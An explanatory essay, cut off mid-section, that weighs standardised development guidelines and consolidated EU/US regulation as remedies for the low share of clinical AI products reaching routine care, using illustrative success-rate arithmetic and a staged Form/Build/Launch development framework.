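# Standardised Product Development and Regulatory Consolidation as Remedies for Failed Translation of Healthcare AI

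## Clinical AI products and how few reach routine care

A clinical AI product is software that uses machine learning and is sold or supplied for diagnosing, predicting, monitoring or treating disease. In machine learning, developers fit a statistical model to past cases instead of writing the decision rules by hand, and the model then produces an output for each new patient. Some of these products mark suspicious areas on a mammogram. Others move the head scans most likely to show a bleed to the top of a radiologist's list, or alert ward staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.

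Researchers have published thousands of clinical AI models, but few reach routine care. In *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Madai and Higgins (2021) took this as a sign that the whole route from laboratory to clinic was failing. They looked for causes in five areas, from poor data to unprofessional product development. For product development, they thought the remedy was "obvious". The field should standardise the work through best-practice guidelines that run from founding a company to market launch, and consolidate regulation by replacing overlapping or unclear sets of rules with one coherent set. They expected this to raise the share of projects that succeed. The size of any improvement depends on where projects fail and how success is defined.

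### When software is a medical device

Most clinical AI products are legally medical devices. The European Union regulates them mainly under the Medical Devices Regulation (2017/745, the MDR), while a sister regulation, the IVDR (2017/746), covers laboratory tests. Under the MDR, software is a device if its manufacturer states a medical purpose for it. A program intended to find lung nodules on a scan is therefore a device, but one that books patients into the scanner is not, even if its algorithm is sophisticated.

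In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists software for running a health facility, encouraging a healthy lifestyle, keeping patient records, and storing or displaying certain data. The Act also excluded some software that advises doctors, provided that, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice. Developers can find it hard to tell whether their software counts as a medical device.

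Before a device goes on sale in the EU, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the legal requirements. The manufacturer may then put the CE mark on it. The MDR sorts devices by risk into four classes, I, IIa, IIb and III, with III the highest. According to the European Commission's *Study on the deployment of AI in healthcare* (2025), manufacturers of class I products certify themselves, while products in the higher classes need an evaluation by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. Of 50 AI products for radiology that came onto the EU market between January 2021 and June 2024, half were in class IIa.

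In the United States, a single public agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reviews medical devices through three routes. Nearly all AI devices take the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that the product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, usually without running a new clinical trial. The De Novo route is for low- and moderate-risk devices with no equivalent on the market. Premarket approval, for high-risk devices, is the route that requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness.

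### Exploratory and confirmatory studies

An exploratory study looks for promising ideas by trying many models and possible uses on existing patient records. A confirmatory study tests whether one of those ideas works. The investigators decide in advance which patients to include, which outcome to measure and how to analyse the data, and they enrol enough people to detect a real effect.

A team that tests many models can find one that looks good by chance. Suppose it tries 20 useless models, each with a 5% chance of looking good by accident. If the accidents are independent, the chance that at least one model looks good is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The team can then honestly report good results for a model that doesn't work. Journals make this problem worse when they prefer positive results.

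Madai and Higgins argue that exploratory work justifies spending money on the candidates that survive it and exposing patients to trials of them. They object to the false positives that flood the field and make good candidates hard to pick out, not to the number of ideas tried. Confirmatory studies are also expensive, so Madai and Higgins think these studies will happen only as part of developing a product. After a grant has produced a good paper, the researcher usually needs another funder to continue.

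They warn people from other branches of machine learning that the usual test, training on part of the data and measuring accuracy on the rest, is generally inadequate for a clinical model. This is because the held-back patients come from the same hospitals as the training patients, with the same scanners and recording habits.

### Translation as a chain of steps

Translation is the path from a first working prototype to a product in routine care that benefits patients. The table divides this path into steps, because "this AI tool succeeded" means something different at each one. It also gives a success rate for each step, which applies only to the products that got through the step before. The rates are invented and serve only to show the arithmetic.

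| Step | What counts as success | Invented rate | Left of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | The model works on its developers' own data | – | 100 |
| External validation | It stays accurate on patients from places that supplied no training data | 40% | 40 |
| Certification | It passes the legal check and may go on sale | 50% | 20 |
| Confirmatory trial | A pre-planned study finds the claimed effect | 50% | 10 |
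| Purchase | A hospital or health system pays for it | 40% | 4 |
| Routine use | Staff use it in ordinary care once the pilot is over | 50% | 2 |
| Patient benefit | Patients do better than they would have done without it | 50% | 1 |

The overall rate is the product of the step rates: 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.01, or one prototype in a hundred. It is this low even though at least 40% of the prototypes that reach each step in the table get through it.

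If a reform raises the certification rate from 50% to 75% and changes nothing else, the total rises by a factor of 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5, so 100 prototypes yield 1.5 useful products on average instead of one. If every validated product passed certification, they would yield two, and the other 98 prototypes would still fail to become useful products. In general, raising a step's rate from p to q multiplies the total by q/p, wherever the step is in the chain. Perfecting a step multiplies the total by 1/p, so the steps with the lowest rates have the most room for improvement.

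The steps are not independent, which complicates the proposed remedy. Easier certification helps only if it lets through products good enough to succeed in the later steps. Raising the certification rate from 50% to 75% sends 30 products into trials instead of 20. If the extra ten are weaker and all fail, the trial success rate drops from a half to a third, and the number reaching routine care stays at one.

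The success rate can also rise without more useful products reaching patients. Suppose better guidance persuades developers to abandon 50 of the 100 prototypes at the start, and all 50 would have failed external validation anyway. The success rate doubles from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50, but there is still only one useful product. Reducing the number of doomed attempts is one of Madai and Higgins's aims, and it would save money. But a higher success rate alone would not show whether more good products had reached patients or developers had just made fewer doomed attempts.

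Products do not always take these steps in order. Many American devices reach the market before any confirmatory trial, and some never have one. A sepsis alarm from the records company Epic came into wide use without the evidence that should come first. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of US hospitals had deployed the alarm, yet it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. It would still count as a success if translation were measured by purchases or routine use.

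### How far published models get

Most published counts cover only one or two steps on the path from development to routine care, and each has its own denominator. Following one set of products along the whole path would give actual rates for each step and resolve much of the uncertainty.

The evidence is most detailed for intensive care. *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit* (Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues, 2025) graded 1,263 studies published between July 2020 and June 2024 on a nine-level readiness scale adapted from NASA. Of these, 936 (74%) were at level 4 or below, meaning a prototype at most, and another 302 (24%) had reached external validation. Only 25 (2%) had connected a model to a working clinical environment. Five of those ran the model without showing staff the results, five tested whether it was feasible in the workflow,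 and 15 measured its effectiveness. No study reached level 9, integration in clinical practice.

If the levels are treated as sequential steps, about 26% of the studies reached external validation, and about 8% of those went on to a clinical setting. Between 2020 and 2024, the share of studies doing external validation rose from 14% to 34%, while the share going further rose only from 1% to 3%. The models' purposes may partly explain why so few studies reached a clinical setting. Predicting death was the most common aim among the earlier-stage studies (403 of 1,238), but none of the 25 studies that reached a clinical setting had that aim. Those studies mainly involved interpreting video and images.

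These figures come from papers, though, and a paper only records a model's stage of development when it was written. Some of the 936 prototypes may have progressed since, and a company can sell a product to intensive care units without publishing anything. The 2% is therefore a fair description of the literature but a rougher guide to what happened to the models in it.

*Implementation frameworks for end-to-end clinical AI* (van der Vegt, Scott and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a staged hospital framework named SALIENT, compared 45 AI systems implemented over ten years with more than 15,000 research papers on AI in healthcare in 2020 alone. This older, much-repeated comparison is useful historical evidence that people wrote a great deal about medical AI and very little about putting it to use, but the ratio of 0.3% is not a success rate. The 45 is the number of articles kept in a literature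 review, *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care Practice* (Sharma, Savage and colleagues, 2022), which began with 9,218 records and selected articles published between December 2011 and February 2022. One article describes a project that failed at a German hospital, another covers three systems in Vienna, and several concern software that is not a clinical AI product, such as operating-room scheduling in Seville, medical drones in Ghana and video audits of hand-washing. The 15,000 papers are a single year's output on every aspect of the subject.

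The European Commission study by PwC EU Services and Open Evidence found 553 EU-funded projects on AI in healthcare over roughly ten years, with a combined budget of about €3.53 billion. The count comes from a search of the CORDIS project database for "Artificial Intelligence" and "Healthcare", so it misses projects that used other words and will include some that never set out to build a product. The study did not track what became of the projects, and its chapter on the state of deployment does not contain the claim, which has circulated alongside the count, that under 10% of them reached deployment.

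The nearest numbers in that chapter measure other things. One is an estimate that fewer than 5% of US healthcare organisations had adopted AI tools, which Goldfarb and colleagues inferred from job advertisements posted between 2015 and 2018. The others are the study's own scenarios for adoption in Europe, which put it at 5% in the slow case (taken from that estimate), 27% in the middle case and 48% in the fast case. That wide range mostly reflects uncertainty. The under-10% figure may be about right, but the 553 projects do not support it.

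### Authorised products and the evidence behind them

Counts of authorised products are firmer, at least in the United States. The FDA keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices and last updated it on 4 September 2026, according to its *CDRH New*. Mesko, in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries that month, up from 1,451 a year earlier. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them and cardiology, the second-largest group, for 154. The FDA authorised 1,553 through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. The true total is probably higher, since the FDA says its device lists are not comprehensive.

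Europe has no comparable list, so the total number of CE-marked clinical AI products can only be guessed. The best count covers only radiology and comes from a register that a team at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands built from information supplied by vendors. In October 2024 it held 214 CE-marked products, according to the European Commission study. Comparing that figure with the FDA's radiology total is a poor way to judge which system lets more products through, because the dates and inclusion rules differ. The OECD's *AI in healthcare* recommends an EU-wide registry of CE-marked healthcare AI modelled on the FDA's list, with summaries of training data and clinical validation for each product.

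Estimates of how many authorised AI products on the FDA's list have supporting evidence range from more than half to almost none, because research teams differed in what they counted as evidence.

Under the loosest definition of clinical evidence, the results are tolerable. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices authorised up to August 2024. They found a clinical performance study for 505 (56%), no study for 218 (24%) and missing information for 180 (20%). An earlier survey, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar share, 368 of 691 devices (53%) cleared up to 2023.

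These "studies" are often tests of accuracy on stored images. Only six of those 368 were randomised trials. Among 717 radiology devices with available documents, *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* found that 33 (5%) had been tested prospectively, meaning on patients enrolled for the purpose. Just 56 (8%) had been tested with a human in the loop. This low figure is a concern because clinicians work alongside most of these products, and an accurate program can still fail to improve the decisions of the doctor who reads its output.

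In the strictest count, Abulibdeh and colleagues examined 1,357 devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They could link 34 (2.5%) to a registered trial, 12 (0.9%) to a peer-reviewed publication, and three (0.2%) to a study whose main outcome mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or readmission. Most of the 34 trials measured diagnostic accuracy or another substitute for such outcomes. Radiology, with 1,059 devices, had three registered trials.

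The 0.2% figure is almost certainly too low. The team used software to extract trial numbers from the FDA's summary pages and search PubMed for device names, which could easily miss a trial that began after clearance or a paper that used a different product name. But even if the search missed nine out of every ten patient-outcome studies, the true number would be only about 30 devices, or 2%. For most authorised products, nobody has publicly shown that patients are better off, though some of these products may well do good. The equivalent share for CE-marked products is harder to estimate. The European Commission study describes the evidence for commercial radiology software as scarce but gives no percentage.

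### Who is using them

Surveys show much higher use than the counts above suggest. In a European Society of Radiology member survey, 274 of 572 respondents (48%) reported using AI in clinical practice, and a similar American College of Radiology survey found about 35%. People who like AI are more likely to answer such surveys, and some respondents count older rule-based software as AI.

In the European Commission study, 29 of the 46 healthcare professionals based in the EU (63%) said they had used AI tools in practice, but when asked which tools, only 20 of the 46 (43%) could give evidence of using an actual AI medical device. Across the whole survey, four of those who said they had used AI tools named ChatGPT. Developers in the EU described 28 of their tools in detail, of which 13 were in deployment and most of the others were still in pilots, trials or development.

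The ChatGPT answers point to a second route into the clinic that bypasses the chain. According to Mesko, no device on the FDA's list used generative AI as of September 2026. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that the first large language model to carry a CE mark as a medical device in Europe was Prof Valmed, a class IIb product of 2025 that searches a curated library of guidelines and papers to answer doctors' questions. Doctors were already using generative AI by then. In a February 2024 survey of 1,006 British general practitioners, 20% reported using it in clinical practice, some of them to suggest diagnoses. Of 61 studies in *Artificial Intelligence in Outpatient Primary Care*, six described tools in active use, and five of those concerned generative AI. A general-purpose chatbot that nobody sells for a medical purpose does not go through conformity assessment, so reforming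 that process would leave this kind of use largely unchanged.

Inclusion in clinical guidelines, in which professional societies and health authorities recommend how to treat patients, is another marker of routine care. In July 2021, Madai and Higgins knew of no AI tool that guidelines included as a standard of care. However, four months earlier, the World Health Organization had accepted in its tuberculosis screening guideline that software may replace human readers in interpreting digital chest X-rays of people aged 15 and over. That recommendation was conditional and didn't make the software a standard of care, so on a strict reading the two statements can both be true. What Madai and Higgins knew in mid-2021 also doesn't show that guidelines in 2026 omit AI. Inclusion in a guideline means that a panel found the evidence good enough to permit or advise use, but a hospital still has to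 buy the software and its staff have to find it worth using.

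## The argument that standardisation and merged regulation will raise success

Madai and Higgins make their case for the remedy in a few paragraphs of an article of just under 3,000 words. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. Funders, founders and investors do not understand how to develop and finance clinical AI products.
2. Investors treat these products like consumer software, although the regulatory burden is closer to that of biotech, the industry that turns biological research into drugs.
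3. Written best-practice guidelines and consolidated regulation would supply the missing knowledge and certainty.
4. Therefore a larger share of projects would succeed.

Madai and Higgins offer no data on the effect of this "obvious" remedy. They do not compare projects that followed guidelines with projects that didn't, or estimate how far the success rate would rise. They had been more cautious a year earlier in *From Bit To Bedside* (Higgins and Madai, 2020), which presented a development framework that would "hopefully" increase success rates. They drew on their own work on medical AI products, where they had seen "enormous waste". That experience is evidence of the problem, but little evidence that the framework would solve it. They also disclosed a stake in the matter. Higgins advised healthcare AI companies as a freelancer, and Madai held a senior post at a company that develops such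 products and advises others on doing so.

Of the five problem areas in the 2021 paper, the remedy directly addresses only product development. In precision medicine, which tailors treatment to subgroups of patients, confirmatory trials are expensive because each subgroup needs enough patients. In reproducible science, the problems are poorly described studies and cherry-picked results. Madai and Higgins propose standards there too, but for reporting research. Medical data often contain many variables on few patients, and records may lack reliable outcomes. In the area of causality, the problem is that models learn correlations that do not hold for new patients. A company could follow every product development guideline and still not have enough well-labelled data. Guidelines might help indirectly, by making a team face such problems before it has spent most of its money.

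### Four different reforms

Standardisation and consolidation are easy to confuse with harmonisation and deregulation, and people who support one of these reforms often oppose another.

Standardisation gives developers a common way of working and can leave the law unchanged. For example, *FUTURE-AI* (2023), an international consensus guideline, asks manufacturers to adopt best practices for responsible AI. Harmonisation makes the rules of different countries or sectors compatible. Britain would be harmonising if it kept its post-Brexit device rules close enough to the EU's for manufacturers to reuse their evidence. Consolidation replaces several laws with one, as the MDR did with two older directives. Deregulation removes or loosens requirements. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to relax the classification rules for certain devices and to drop fixed five-year recertification.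 Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* lists both changes among the most discussed parts of the package.

Higgins and Madai want standardisation and consolidation but reject deregulation. In their view, lower barriers tend to shift spending from clinical validation to experts who know the shortcuts, and later to insurance against the product's risks. They give no figures for this. Gilbert, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Learning From Experience and Finding the Right Balance*, argue for "better regulation" rather than more or less regulation. They warn that British deregulation could undo harmonisation and create more work for manufacturers selling in both markets. They also preferred flexible guidelines under the MDR to a new AI law. The Paragon Institute (2024), an American think tank, fears that misguided regulation will raise costs and hold back medical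 advances, and it objects to new rules that duplicate existing ones. It could welcome a merger that removed duplicate rules but oppose one that added requirements.

### Ignorance or incentive

Developers report that they lack regulatory knowledge. In *PMDedu*, a survey of people developing medical devices for children, 74% of company respondents reported a high need for more education on device regulation. Among academic investigators, 42% found it difficult to identify their device's class. But 92% of the startups already knew their device's class, so many of the companies that wanted more education already had this basic knowledge. The survey covered devices in general, and AI developers who come from consumer software may know less. Universities, where many prototypes begin, often can't supply this knowledge because most have limited regulatory expertise, according to *Software to manage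 regulatory workflows for medical device development*.

The best evidence that ignorance isn't the whole explanation comes from Madai and Higgins themselves. They write that founders have "muddied the waters" because it suits them to suggest that a medical product can combine the easy deployment of consumer AI with the high revenues of healthcare. In the 2020 paper, founders "whether unscrupulous or naive" attract money by presenting their product as ordinary software or by claiming that it isn't a medical device. Investors then expect a return within a few years, and the founders cut corners to show quick progress. The project fails when it has to meet the requirements for certification and clinical validation. Guidelines wouldn't prevent this when founders mislead investors knowingly, because those founders don't lack the information that guidelines provide.

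The best reply is that the guideline is for the investor. The founder's story persuades only while the investor can't check it. If a published path recommends that a product have data from several hospitals and a certification plan by a given stage, an investor can ask to see them. A founder with an honest timetable then no longer loses out to one who invents theirs. Higgins and Madai similarly write that early-stage funders need to learn the true timelines. On this account, investors' ignorance gives founders an incentive to invent timetables, and guidance could reduce both the ignorance and the incentive.

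Guidance would not solve the rest of the incentive problem. Biotech investors usually get their money back when the company goes public or a larger company, often a pharmaceutical firm, buys it. Higgins and Madai found in 2020 that few large buyers had emerged for medical AI. Investors who understand this may decline to invest, so better knowledge could reduce funding for the field.

*Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (2024) mostly blames incentives. It argues that regulation, reimbursement and business models are disconnected, so companies have too little reason to test how their products perform in real use. It adds that gaps in reimbursement lead companies to set prices that recover development costs without necessarily improving care. Even so, one of its three recommendations is to develop assessment standards through shared guidelines. The others are rigorous evaluation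 before and after deployment, and sustainable business models.

Comparing newcomers with experienced device manufacturers would help to separate the two explanations. If ignorance is the main obstacle, experienced firms should finish a much larger share of similar projects, whereas both groups should do badly if the obstacle is that nobody pays for good products.

### How far the biotech comparison holds

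Madai and Higgins make the comparison with biotech partly because they hope that funders who accept it will switch to forms of finance that suit slow, heavily regulated products. *Software to manage regulatory workflows for medical device development* gives a range of 3 to 10 years and $31–94 million for medical devices in general to reach the market.

The comparison with drugs is weak, though, as a description of what the law requires for much of the field. A company developing a new drug normally has to test it on people in a series of trials before selling it. Most AI devices in the United States take the 510(k) route, usually without a new clinical trial. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review of 903 AI devices on the American market in which only 8% of the clinical investigations were prospective and 2% were randomised.

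Higgins and Madai could answer that meeting the legal minimum is not enough to sell a product. They argue that customers have no real incentive to buy without proof that it improves care or cuts costs, and that this proof will almost always require a randomised trial. They also designed their framework mainly for medium- and high-risk products. If so, the comparison suits software that chooses a patient's treatment better than software that reorders a radiologist's list. But then much of the burden comes from hospitals, payers and guideline panels, and merging the regulations would not make the trials they require cheaper. Guidance could at least warn founders to budget for those trials.

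The comparison with drug development also raises a problem for the conclusion, because most drugs that enter human trials fail even though they follow a thoroughly standardised path. Madai and Higgins admire the specialists who prepare the evidence for drug regulators. These specialists probably do prevent avoidable failures, but they can't make an ineffective product work. Unlike a drug's molecule, software also changes after launch. Higgins and Madai recognise this, writing that software would "not be worth much" if every minor bug fix needed a complete clinical trial. Clinical AI therefore needs rules for updates that it can't borrow from biotech.

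### Guidance when the rules keep changing

There is real demand for clearer rules. Higgins (2020) wrote that no clear pathways for regulating medical AI existed, and offered a guide to assembling the evidence for certification. Semedo, Valpaços and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*, reviewed 70 studies and found that 62 described problems with the regulatory framework. Common complaints were the overlap between the MDR and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and the lack of harmonised standards. Products that follow these European technical standards are presumed to meet the legal requirements the standards cover. Some companies were using American guidance to navigate the European process. Almost nine in ten of the studies had an author at a university. Because the review counts what authors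 wrote, it shows that the complaint is widespread, but not how many products the problem has stopped.

A single new law may not bring certainty, and the MDR is a discouraging case. It runs to 175 pages, against 60 for the main directive it replaced. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* cites an industry survey in which 59% of respondents named lack of clarity as one of their greatest challenges. Gilbert and colleagues attribute the worst of the damage to limited capacity. Manufacturers faced many new requirements while there were too few notified bodies to assess their products, and some products failed to reach the market. The MDR shows that one law can leave developers as uncertain as several did, especially if nobody is available to apply it. Merging the laws may not have caused these problems, though, since the MDR also tightened the requirements.

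European rules have also kept changing. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026, following a political deal. *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?* (Wery, 2026) reports that the deal postponed deadlines and removed double regulation. Parliament is still considering the Commission's proposal to change the MDR. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the original text. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that Parliament will vote in December.

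Regulations can change while a clinical AI product is still in development. The 2020 framework, whose phases are Form, Build and Launch, allows up to nine years from forming the first team to reaching the market. A team that started in 2021 and followed the best legal guidance available could still be developing its product in 2030, under rules that did not exist when it began.

Much of the advice in the 2020 framework doesn't depend on the details of the law. A team still has to confirm that doctors need the product, gather data from several hospitals and plan a trial. Guidelines are also easier to revise than legislation, and a small team that can't follow every amendment may need them most when the law is changing. But advice on legal requirements stays useful only if somebody keeps it up to date, and each attempt to simplify the law makes more of it obsolete. Even so, speakers at a conference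 in Barcelona in November 2026 asked for a more streamlined European framework for AI in healthcare products, according to RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*.

### Standards that come too early

A standard spreads whatever practice it describes, including a mistaken one. Once manufacturers have built their procedures around it, changing course is expensive.

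Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making*, blame the translational gap on technology-centred design. Developers often choose a prediction task because the data are available and the result is easy to score, whereas doctors spend their time managing how a patient's condition changes. Sokol and colleagues give the example of two patients, one getting worse and the other recovering, whose measurements match at one moment. A model given only those measurements makes the same prediction for both, though one will soon need critical care and the other is ready to go home. A standard that rewarded accuracy on such tasks would entrench technology-centred design.

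An early standard could also get trial design wrong. Higgins and Madai treat the randomised trial as an almost universal requirement, but some authors reviewed by Semedo and colleagues doubt that the classical design suits devices that continue to learn in use. The reviewed studies also describe strong lobbying over the content of standards. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) goes further and says there will probably never be a universal procedure for building a safe, robust and fair system.

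Higgins and Madai's framework answers part of this well because it mostly lists what a team must decide at each stage and leaves open how to carry out the decision. A requirement to confirm the clinical need doesn't go out of date when a new kind of model appears. It would also catch some of the projects that Sokol and colleagues complain about, since the framework treats work on an unconfirmed need as the biggest early risk.

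But a guideline general enough to last may not tell a founder what a notified body will accept. Madai and Higgins expect standardisation to give people "guidance and security", but that security depends on detail. One compromise is to standardise how organisations manage their work and let them revise the technical content. In *Implementing quality management systems to close the AI translation gap*, Overgaard, Graham and colleagues (2023) propose this for hospitals and other healthcare organisations. A quality management system is a set of documented procedures for designing, testing, changing and monitoring a product. They think such systems have the potential to close the translation gap, a more modest claim than Madai and Higgins make.

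### Three ways to raise the success rate

Madai and Higgins predict a higher "ratio" of successful translations, and this could mean three different things.

A higher success rate could mean that teams start fewer hopeless projects, for instance because funders have learned to recognise weak proposals. That would spare patients pointless trials, but the earlier example of 50 abandoned prototypes showed that the rate can double this way without yielding any more products. The number of products rises only if funders move the money saved to better projects.

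Raising success could also mean that a larger number of sound projects reach the end, which is what patients would notice. Higgins and Madai describe how a team can make a wrong assumption about the certification it needs and discover the mistake so late that the company fails, even if the product was good. Guidance could prevent that. The argument depends heavily on how many good products fail this way, and neither paper gives an estimate.

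Finally, projects could finish sooner. Suppose teams start 20 projects a year and 10% of them succeed. After ten years they have started 200. If development takes eight years, only the 40 projects from the first two years could have finished, and four have succeeded, or 2% of those started. If it takes five years, 100 could have finished and ten have succeeded, or 5%. The measured rate more than doubles, although each project is as likely to succeed as before. Patients get six products earlier, but in both cases the field produces two a year once the first products have arrived. Speed was not the main aim for Higgins and Madai, who criticised attempts to hurry development to the detriment of patients.

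Demanding standards deter good projects as well as bad ones, so any of these gains could come with a loss. Semedo and colleagues report that the regulatory and financial burden favours large companies, although startups and other small firms often drive innovation. CPI's *Beyond the Algorithm* argues that the FDA's developing rules for AI will concentrate the market by leading buyers to prefer vendors that are ready for regulation. Small hospitals can face a similar burden. In Harvard's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026), the law professor Glenn Cohen discusses recommendations for using AI in care from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI. He and his colleagues judged the recommendations a good start but wanted changes to ease the burden on small hospital systems.

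Suppose 10 of 100 projects would have succeeded, and a new standard drives away 50 projects, including three of those ten. The success rate rises from 10% to 14%, but patients get seven useful products instead of ten.

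## A staged path from prototype to certified product

A standardised development path is a published sequence of stages for every product, with set tasks and evidence at each stage. Higgins and Madai drew one up in 2020 with three phases, Form, Build and Launch. In every phase, the team works in four domains: clinical, regulatory, data and algorithm. They warn that if one domain lags behind the others, risks build up that can later end the project.

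| Phase | What enters | What the team must decide | What leaves | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form (6–12 months) | A clinician's idea and, usually, one hospital's data | Whether the need is real and somebody will pay; how the law will treat the product; whether the team may use the data | A proof of concept | Nobody has confirmed the clinical need |
| Build (18 months to 5 years, or 2 to 5 years) | The proof of concept and a committed team | When to begin certifiable development; where to get outside data; whether to rebuild the model | Software that meets the need and is ready for certification and trials | The model works only on its home data, or the team learns too late that it misjudged the certification |
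| Launch (up to 3 years) | A frozen version of the software | How to design the trial; how to handle updates and fault reports after sale | A certified, clinically validated product | The model or its design fails in real use, or certification takes far longer than planned |

Higgins and Madai give two minimum lengths for the Build phase, a shorter one where they define it and a longer one where they describe it in detail.

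### What to decide, not how

Higgins and Madai list the decisions a company must make and leave the methods open. They call this a "decision perspective", a term from Krishnan and Ulrich's 2001 review of product development research. It rests on the observation that companies making very different products face much the same decisions. For example, the makers of a mammogram reader and of a sepsis alarm both need to know early how the law will classify their product. One might hire a consultant and the other might ask its hospital's spin-out office, but the framework requires both to settle the question during Form.

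This makes the framework usable for many kinds of product, but it doesn't set criteria for passing each step. A team must confirm the clinical need before moving on, yet Higgins and Madai don't specify how many clinicians to interview or which answers should end the project. Two teams could follow every step and reach opposite conclusions about the same idea. An investor who asks to see a team's plans for data and certification therefore still needs expert help to judge them.

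### Form

A hypothetical team of two radiologists and a programmer wants to build software that reads screening mammograms. According to Lund University, two breast radiologists normally read each mammogram, and these specialists are in short supply. The software could save money by letting one radiologist do the work of two, or help patients by finding more cancers. Customers have no reason to buy it until the team proves at least one of these benefits.

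The founders are poor judges of whether their tool is needed because the idea is theirs. Higgins and Madai write that experts are good at spotting problems but can fall in love with their own solutions too quickly. The two radiologists should therefore ask colleagues at other hospitals, and whoever pays for screening, whether they need the tool before the programmer builds much of it. *From bedside to bench* recommends an early implementation plan that sets out who could use the tool, where in the patient's care and with what support. Such a plan can stop a team from investing in a model that no hospital could use.

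Higgins and Madai advise the team to learn what regulatory requirements lie ahead but not yet to develop the software to medical-device standards, because most projects fail long before a pilot study. They also recommend professional help. Their paper names the European Medicines Agency as the EU's medical device regulator, but that agency deals mainly with medicines, and notified bodies assess devices. The error suggests why a team might need such help.

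The radiologists' hospital has an archive of old mammograms, which may be less useful than they hope. Many clinicians do not know that the law can stop them from sharing patient data for commercial use, so a team that forms around promised data can end up with none. Data the team can lawfully use will still reflect one hospital's scanners and patients. Higgins and Madai treat the first dataset as a research tool that the team will probably outgrow, and they want a written plan for the data that should follow.

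The programmer should try several methods and compare them on a measure that matters to doctors. Some methods do very well on a small dataset but fail on a larger, more varied one. Cherry-picking results for the next funding application, though tempting, only moves the failure into the Build stage, where it costs more.

### Build

The team now collects mammograms from other hospitals to test whether its model still works. Higgins and Madai report that teams frequently have to rebuild their models from scratch at this point. They recommend working with partner clinics that the project's initiator does not control. Staff who answer to the initiator may hesitate to criticise the product, and other clinics have different equipment and habits.

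A model can also score well for the wrong reason. If the hospital that supplied most of the cancer cases also uses an unusual scanner, the model may learn to recognise the scanner instead of the tumours. Its accuracy will look excellent until it is used at a hospital where every patient goes through that type of scanner and few have cancer. Higgins and Madai suggest that explainable AI, meaning methods that show what drove a model's output, could expose this kind of error.

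If clinical practice has changed since the hospitals took the archived images, the team may have to run a new study just to collect data. It will also need separate data later, because the dataset used to build a model can rarely be used to validate it.

Meanwhile, the product keeps changing. The hypothetical team might set out to sort mammograms by cancer risk but end up measuring breast density because that is easier. Higgins and Madai see a strong risk that a team will finish with software that works well but no longer meets the original need, so they want the team to keep checking the need throughout. The team also needs many rounds of interviews and testing to build an interface that doctors like. Higgins and Madai write that most companies stagnate in this phase. Build and Launch together roughly match what venture capitalists call the "valley of death", when a startup exists but has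 no revenue.

### When to start certifiable development

To get a product certified, a manufacturer has to show how it designed, tested and changed the software. A team can work to that standard from the first day of Build, but this costs a lot and the project may well be abandoned. Or it can write the software quickly and then audit and rework it later, which Higgins and Madai describe as extremely expensive and slow.

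An example with invented figures shows how the choice depends on how many projects survive. Suppose 100 projects enter Build, and working to the certifiable standard adds €150,000 per project in each half of the phase. A team that switches at the halfway point also pays €200,000 to redo its earlier work. A team that waits until Launch pays €1 million to redo everything. The last three columns of the table give the total cost for all 100 projects.

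| Reach the halfway point | Reach Launch | Start at once | Switch halfway | Wait until Launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | €21.0m | €14.0m | €10.0m |
| 60 | 30 | €24.0m | €21.0m | €30.0m |
| 90 | 80 | €28.5m | €31.5m | €80.0m |

In the middle row, starting at once costs 100 × €150,000 for the first half and 60 × €150,000 for the second, for a total of €24 million. Switching halfway costs 60 × (€200,000 + €150,000) = €21 million, and waiting costs 30 × €1 million = €30 million. Waiting is cheapest when few projects survive, and starting at once is cheapest when most do.

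These sums assume that money can always fix the problem, but a company can fail if it discovers a wrong assumption about certification too late. If two of the ten survivors in the top row failed that way, and each would have been worth €5 million, the cost of waiting would rise from €10 million to €20 million, and switching halfway would be the cheapest option.

Higgins and Madai lean towards an early start, because the team will have to keep up these working habits for as long as the product exists. They accept that a later start suits some products, and mainly insist that someone chooses the timing deliberately. This advice is sensible, but the choice depends on the project's chances of survival, which a founder is likely to overrate. A founder who places the project in the bottom row will start at once, even if an outsider would place it in the top row.

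### Launch and the Swedish mammography trial

In the Launch stage, the team freezes the software so that it doesn't change during certification and testing. The team applies for certification, runs a clinical trial and plans for the period after sale, including how it will learn of faults and fix them. Higgins and Madai also want the team to observe whether clinicians in the trial use the software as its designers expected.

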